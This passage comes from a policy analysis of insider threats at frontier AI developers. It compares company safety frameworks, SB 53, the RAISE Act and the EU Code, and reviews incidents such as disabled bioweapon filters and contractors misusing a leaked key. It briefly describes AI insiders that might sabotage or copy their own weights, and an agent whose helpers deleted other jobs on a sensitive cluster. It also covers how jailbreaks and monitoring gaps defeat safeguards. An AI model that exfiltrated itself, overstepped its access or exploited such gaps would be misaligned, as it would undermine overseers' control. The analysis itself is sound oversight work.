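Some security specialists would give extra scrutiny to citizens of rival states. Their best argument is that a government can coerce an employee by threatening relatives in the home country. RAND cites reports that China has intimidated people abroad on a very large scale and that Russia has threatened Ukrainian intelligence officers' families. The NIST text in the draft standard also lists citizenship and nationality among possible criteria for screening outside developers.

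Nationality is still a poor guide to whether a particular person is a threat. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 staff in the earlier example come from one country and all five thieves are among them. Even on this extreme assumption, 99% of the group is innocent. Hanssen and Montes were both Americans, so a rule aimed at foreigners would have missed them. Such a rule might also drive away researchers the company needs and make those who stay less willing to report an approach from a foreign government.

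The company can instead assess the actual risk by asking everyone in a sensitive role, whatever their nationality, the same questions about foreign contacts, debts, outside work and threats to their family. Delaney and colleagues recommend a confidential channel for employees who believe someone is targeting them. An engineer whose parents the police have visited needs help quickly, but is unlikely to ask for it if dismissal is the likely result.

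US security clearances generally require citizenship, so a developer that reserved its most sensitive jobs for people with clearances would exclude many of its researchers, whatever their individual records. It could exclude fewer researchers by requiring clearances only for the small group of people who can copy the weights.

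## What company frameworks and AI laws require

A developer's obligations come partly from its own safety framework, which sets out how it plans to manage severe risks, and partly from a few recent laws. RAND's recommendations are not binding. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, and noted that most risk management was still voluntary.

### Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders

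Anthropic protects the weights of its most capable models under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard. At first the standard's scope excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a government has recruited or coerced. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic widened the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. It released its first model under ASL-3 later that month.

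According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger behind ASL-3 was that a model might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic reasoned that this danger depended on many people gaining access to a model without safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the model, so those employees did not change the risk much.

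A jailbreak may be more likely, as Anthropic argues, but a thief who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could not fix that as it can fix a jailbreak. The number of employees who could steal the weights matters less than Anthropic suggests, because one is enough. The engineers who handle weights are also unusually skilled, so the excluded group may include many of the people with the best access.

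Anthropic's second risk report, published in August 2026, kept the exclusion. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the document, describes ASL-3 as meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Anthropic wrote that no leading developer, itself included, could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. This is useful for a regulator to know, but prosecutors would also ask what the company is doing about a gap it has known of for so long.

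### Anthropic's promises on access and logs

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding list of planned security measures, some already in place. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, and each request would need a hardware key, a justification and a colleague's approval. The company would also plant fake weights as bait, search its offices for listening devices and set up an insider threat program.

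The August 2026 report lists ten controls on weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts and monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic attached caveats to six but redacted them, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. Two-person approval might therefore apply to every copy of the weights or have a significant exception.

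By the time AI can automate most of its research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for "concerning behavior by insiders", whether human or AI. Zvi (2026) judged in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company was not close to completing all the measures it plans for that point.

For the same point, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry guard against malicious insiders with the highest level of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". This is the right goal, since senior people can most easily override a control, but Anthropic won't commit to following the recommendation alone. For now, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether each risk report is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must also approve a report if it relies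 heavily on the argument that other companies' models are just as dangerous.

Anthropic's policy has some features of a compliance program. Staff can report breaches anonymously and choose between recipients, and the board gets a quarterly update on these reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures reduced risk.

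In July 2026 Anthropic also lowered the minimum number of employees who must receive its full risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to 200. It wanted to compartmentalise sensitive information as the company grew. This applies least privilege to safety documents, but it also means fewer colleagues can notice if the public version is misleading.

### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

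The August report also describes two failures that involved contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Anthropic's models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated some 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

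A software setting intended for internal use had turned off the filters' blocking and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations with a model, which flagged 1,197. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors testing the model's safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The result is reassuring about the stored conversations, though a search by one model may have missed some cases.

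Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the filters were off, and the report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low". An outsider who checked the report for completeness and sound reasoning could not have found the fault, because it was in a system the report left out. TD Bank's assessments had a similar weakness, since they listed some payments as covered even though the software never screened them.

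In the second case, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off access within 90 minutes. Bloomberg reported unauthorised use of Mythos that month, so this may be Anthropic's account of the same incident. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, but its own monitoring had not caught people using a model the company considered too dangerous to release.

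Monitoring has gaps among employees too. Rud.is describes a case in which an employee whose AI use was not logged set an AI agent to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic noticed only when the agent's helpers deleted many other jobs. The employee apparently meant no harm, but someone trying to misuse a model could have exploited the same gap. Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring still doesn't cover every employee.

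### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other four developers have made shorter commitments on insiders. Companies revise their frameworks often, so the table lists the version of each one described.

| Framework | Insiders covered | Access and security | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Malicious insiders, in general terms | Stronger security for models it rates as highly capable | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |
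| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Depends on the RAND level it recommends for each danger | SL2 for weapons and hacking risks; SL3 or SL4 for models that speed up or automate AI research | Google's internal review councils |
| Meta, first Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) | No separate standard for insiders | Only a small research team or group of experts may use the riskiest models | Senior managers |
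| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | No separate standard; aims to stop thieves without state backing | Security strong enough to stop such a thief | Managers whom xAI assigns to each risk |

Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment that its safeguards must withstand malicious actors, "either internal or external". This commitment covers more people than Anthropic's standard, which makes an exception for sophisticated insiders. That doesn't mean OpenAI is better protected, since Anthropic may have been more candid about a limit that both companies share. The recorder in OpenAI's meeting room suggests that OpenAI had weaknesses too.

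Google DeepMind's commitment is easier to interpret because it refers to RAND's security levels, which first address insider threats at SL3. A Google model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but could not speed up AI research, would need only SL2, which does not address insiders. Google also describes safeguards for risky internal uses of its models, but these concern models that undermine human control, not staff who misuse models.

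Meta's limit on who may use its riskiest models is sensible, but someone in that small group could still steal one, and the framework has little detail on how Meta would monitor the group. xAI's standard would cover an engineer who steals for a competitor but not one who steals for a foreign government. The standard also concerns theft, while xAI's best-known insider incidents were the edits to Grok's prompt.

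All four companies publish safety test results for at least some of their models. They rarely publish how many employees can access the weights or an unfiltered model, how often people break the access rules, or what happens to those who do.

### A duty to follow your own plan

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which has largely the same text, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, and how it reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively in-house. It must also cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties", which is the clearest reference to insiders in either law.

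Delaney and colleagues point out that the laws set no minimum standard for the plan. Suppose one developer promises that at most 20 people can copy its weights, always with two approvals, while another promises only to "manage access appropriately" and lets 2,000 people copy them. If the first developer lets 21 people copy its weights, it breaks the law, while the second probably complies even though its weights are far less safe.

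The laws let a state enforce promises that were voluntary, and they forbid false statements about catastrophic risk. But they also give companies a reason to promise less, or to keep their more ambitious promises in another document. In December 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, so California may not be able to enforce everything in the policy.

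Under SB 53, a developer may also weaken its plan, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders predated the law but would probably have been legal under it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. That was a good argument for passing the bill, but it also suggests that the bill required little more of those companies.

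### The European Code's measures on insiders

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to a minimum standard. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them either way. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. Appendix 4.4, which Delaney and colleagues cite, covers both human insiders and AI insiders, meaning models that might commit sabotage or copy their own weights out of the company. For people, the main measure is a background check on employees and contractors who can reach unencrypted weights or the systems that control access to them. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same purpose.

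The Code requires companies to do more than write a plan, but it doesn't require them to protect against every insider. It lets each company decide how capable an attacker its security goal must cover, so Anthropic can probably comply while excluding sophisticated insiders from that goal. A background check is also a weak control by itself, and Linwei Ding would probably have passed one.

### When a developer must report an incident

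The table compares the reporting duties under the three sets of rules.

| Rules | Reports on internal use | Deadline for incidents |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours |
| EU Code | A description of how the company uses the model, including to develop other models, and of all security measures | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

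The definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that discovers an engineer has copied a model's weights therefore doesn't have to tell California until someone has been hurt, and by then it may be too late for the state to help. The EU Code requires a first report within five days for a serious security breach that includes the theft of weights, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

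The two state laws concern catastrophes, so most of the insider misuse in earlier sections would fall outside them. They don't require a developer to report a stolen chip design, an engineer who reads a former partner's conversations or an unauthorised change to a chatbot's prompt. Privacy or trade secret laws may apply, but they aren't designed to show an AI regulator whether a company's insider controls work.

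California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the state's AI law. The law's main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, so a single penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission, which has had the power to enforce the EU's rules since August 2026, can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

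There appears to be no public record of a penalty under any of these rules for weak insider controls. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute did not concern insiders, but it shows that when a law holds a company to its own framework, enforcement can depend on how clearly the company wrote it.

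### Means, motive and opportunity

Charnock and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal models a developer must disclose. To fill this gap, Delaney and colleagues wrote an April 2026 guide to producing a report that would satisfy all three sets of rules. They ask developers to argue that their internal use of a model is acceptably safe, and to sort the evidence on insiders by means, motive and opportunity.

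| Factor | Question | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| Means | What could an insider do with this model that a public one wouldn't allow? | Experiments and test scores on biological, chemical and hacking tasks, compared with public models; whether the model refuses harmful requests from staff, and how easily they can get round the refusals |
| Motive | Is anyone inclined to cause harm? | Background checks for high-risk jobs; all breaches of security rules, malicious or not; how the company identifies and handles worrying behaviour; how many people it flagged |
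| Opportunity | Could an insider do it unnoticed? | Numbers of employees and contractors at each level of access, and with unfiltered models; logging and searches for unusual use; limits on copying and approval rules; defences against manipulation and coercion; break-in tests that include insiders; past breaches and the response to them |

A developer could have a good argument on one factor and still be at risk. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first, because each new model can do more. Arguments about opportunity are strongest when someone regularly tests the controls by attacking them.

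The guide treats a low number of flagged employees as evidence of safety, but a company that barely monitors its staff will also flag few people. TD Bank avoided many alerts by switching off the rules that produced them. To interpret the number, a regulator would also need the results of staged thefts.

The guide also recommends that a developer update its report within 14 days if it starts to use a riskier system internally, or if an insider's means, motive or opportunity increases. For example, if a company gives 40 more contractors access to an unfiltered model, the model is no more capable, but more people have an opportunity to misuse it. The company should therefore send the regulator a short update on access and monitoring. Developers should report every three months even if nothing has changed.

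The evidence on insiders would go in a confidential annex for regulators because dishonest employees could use it, like the results of a break-in test, to avoid getting caught. This is a good reason to withhold the threshold that triggers an alert, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. An employee would learn very little from the fact that 60 people can copy the weights, while the public would learn a lot if the number were 2,000.

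Confidential reporting also depends on regulators having the staff and expertise to question the reports, as the guide acknowledges. In California, the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which usually handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes.

### What outside reviewers see

An outside reviewer can check confidential material without making it public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states that, for its review of part of Anthropic's February report, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, along with a separate document on the evidence. That document included an internal review of the report and some results of Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up its research. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk also drew on examples withheld from the public.

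Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only when a report has redactions that matter to its conclusions and covers a model that can automate AI research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, but The Next Web reported in August that it had not done so. The rules for these reviews are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, they must comment on whether the redactions are justified, and they may publish criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information.

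Most outside reviews so far concern AI systems, not employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's own risk report on its Claude Opus 4.6 model similarly leaves out threats in which people intend the harm. Reviewers who already have access to logs and security staff could add questions about human insiders with little extra work.

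### Prosecutors' questions without an answer

The frameworks, laws and reporting guide cover some of what prosecutors ask about a compliance program, mainly on its design.

| Prosecutors' question | Closest requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Has the company assessed its risks? | Frameworks and summaries of risks from internal use | Misuse short of a catastrophe |
| Does the program have money and authority? | Anthropic's responsible officer oversees whether the policy has enough resources | Budgets, staff numbers and requests that managers refused |
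| Is discipline consistent? | The guide asks for breaches of security rules | Penalties, compared by rank |
| Do pay and targets encourage good conduct? | None | Whether bonuses or launch dates reward people who skip controls |
| Does the program work? | Incident reports, and the guide's break-in tests | Detection rates, response times and checks of closed alerts |

The gap on resources is serious because TD Bank could have accurately described its monitoring software, responsible officer and written rules without revealing that it had too little money to run the program properly. An AI developer could meet every requirement in the table with two people reviewing its insider alerts. A regulator could compare the actual size of a developer's security team with RAND's minimum.

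Discipline and incentives get even less attention, perhaps because safety researchers and security engineers wrote most of these documents, while managers and personnel departments control pay and punishment. The omission matters most shortly before a launch. A research director whose bonus depends on the release date has a reason to approve access requests without reading them, and neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires the company to tell a regulator how it sets that bonus.

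The hardest thing to prove with a document is that controls work. Anthropic's August report is better evidence than any of the frameworks because it describes specific failures, how long they lasted and how the company found them. The Next Web noted that no competitor had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. The laws don't reward this openness. A developer that never looked for such failures would have had nothing to disclose and could have reported a lower risk.
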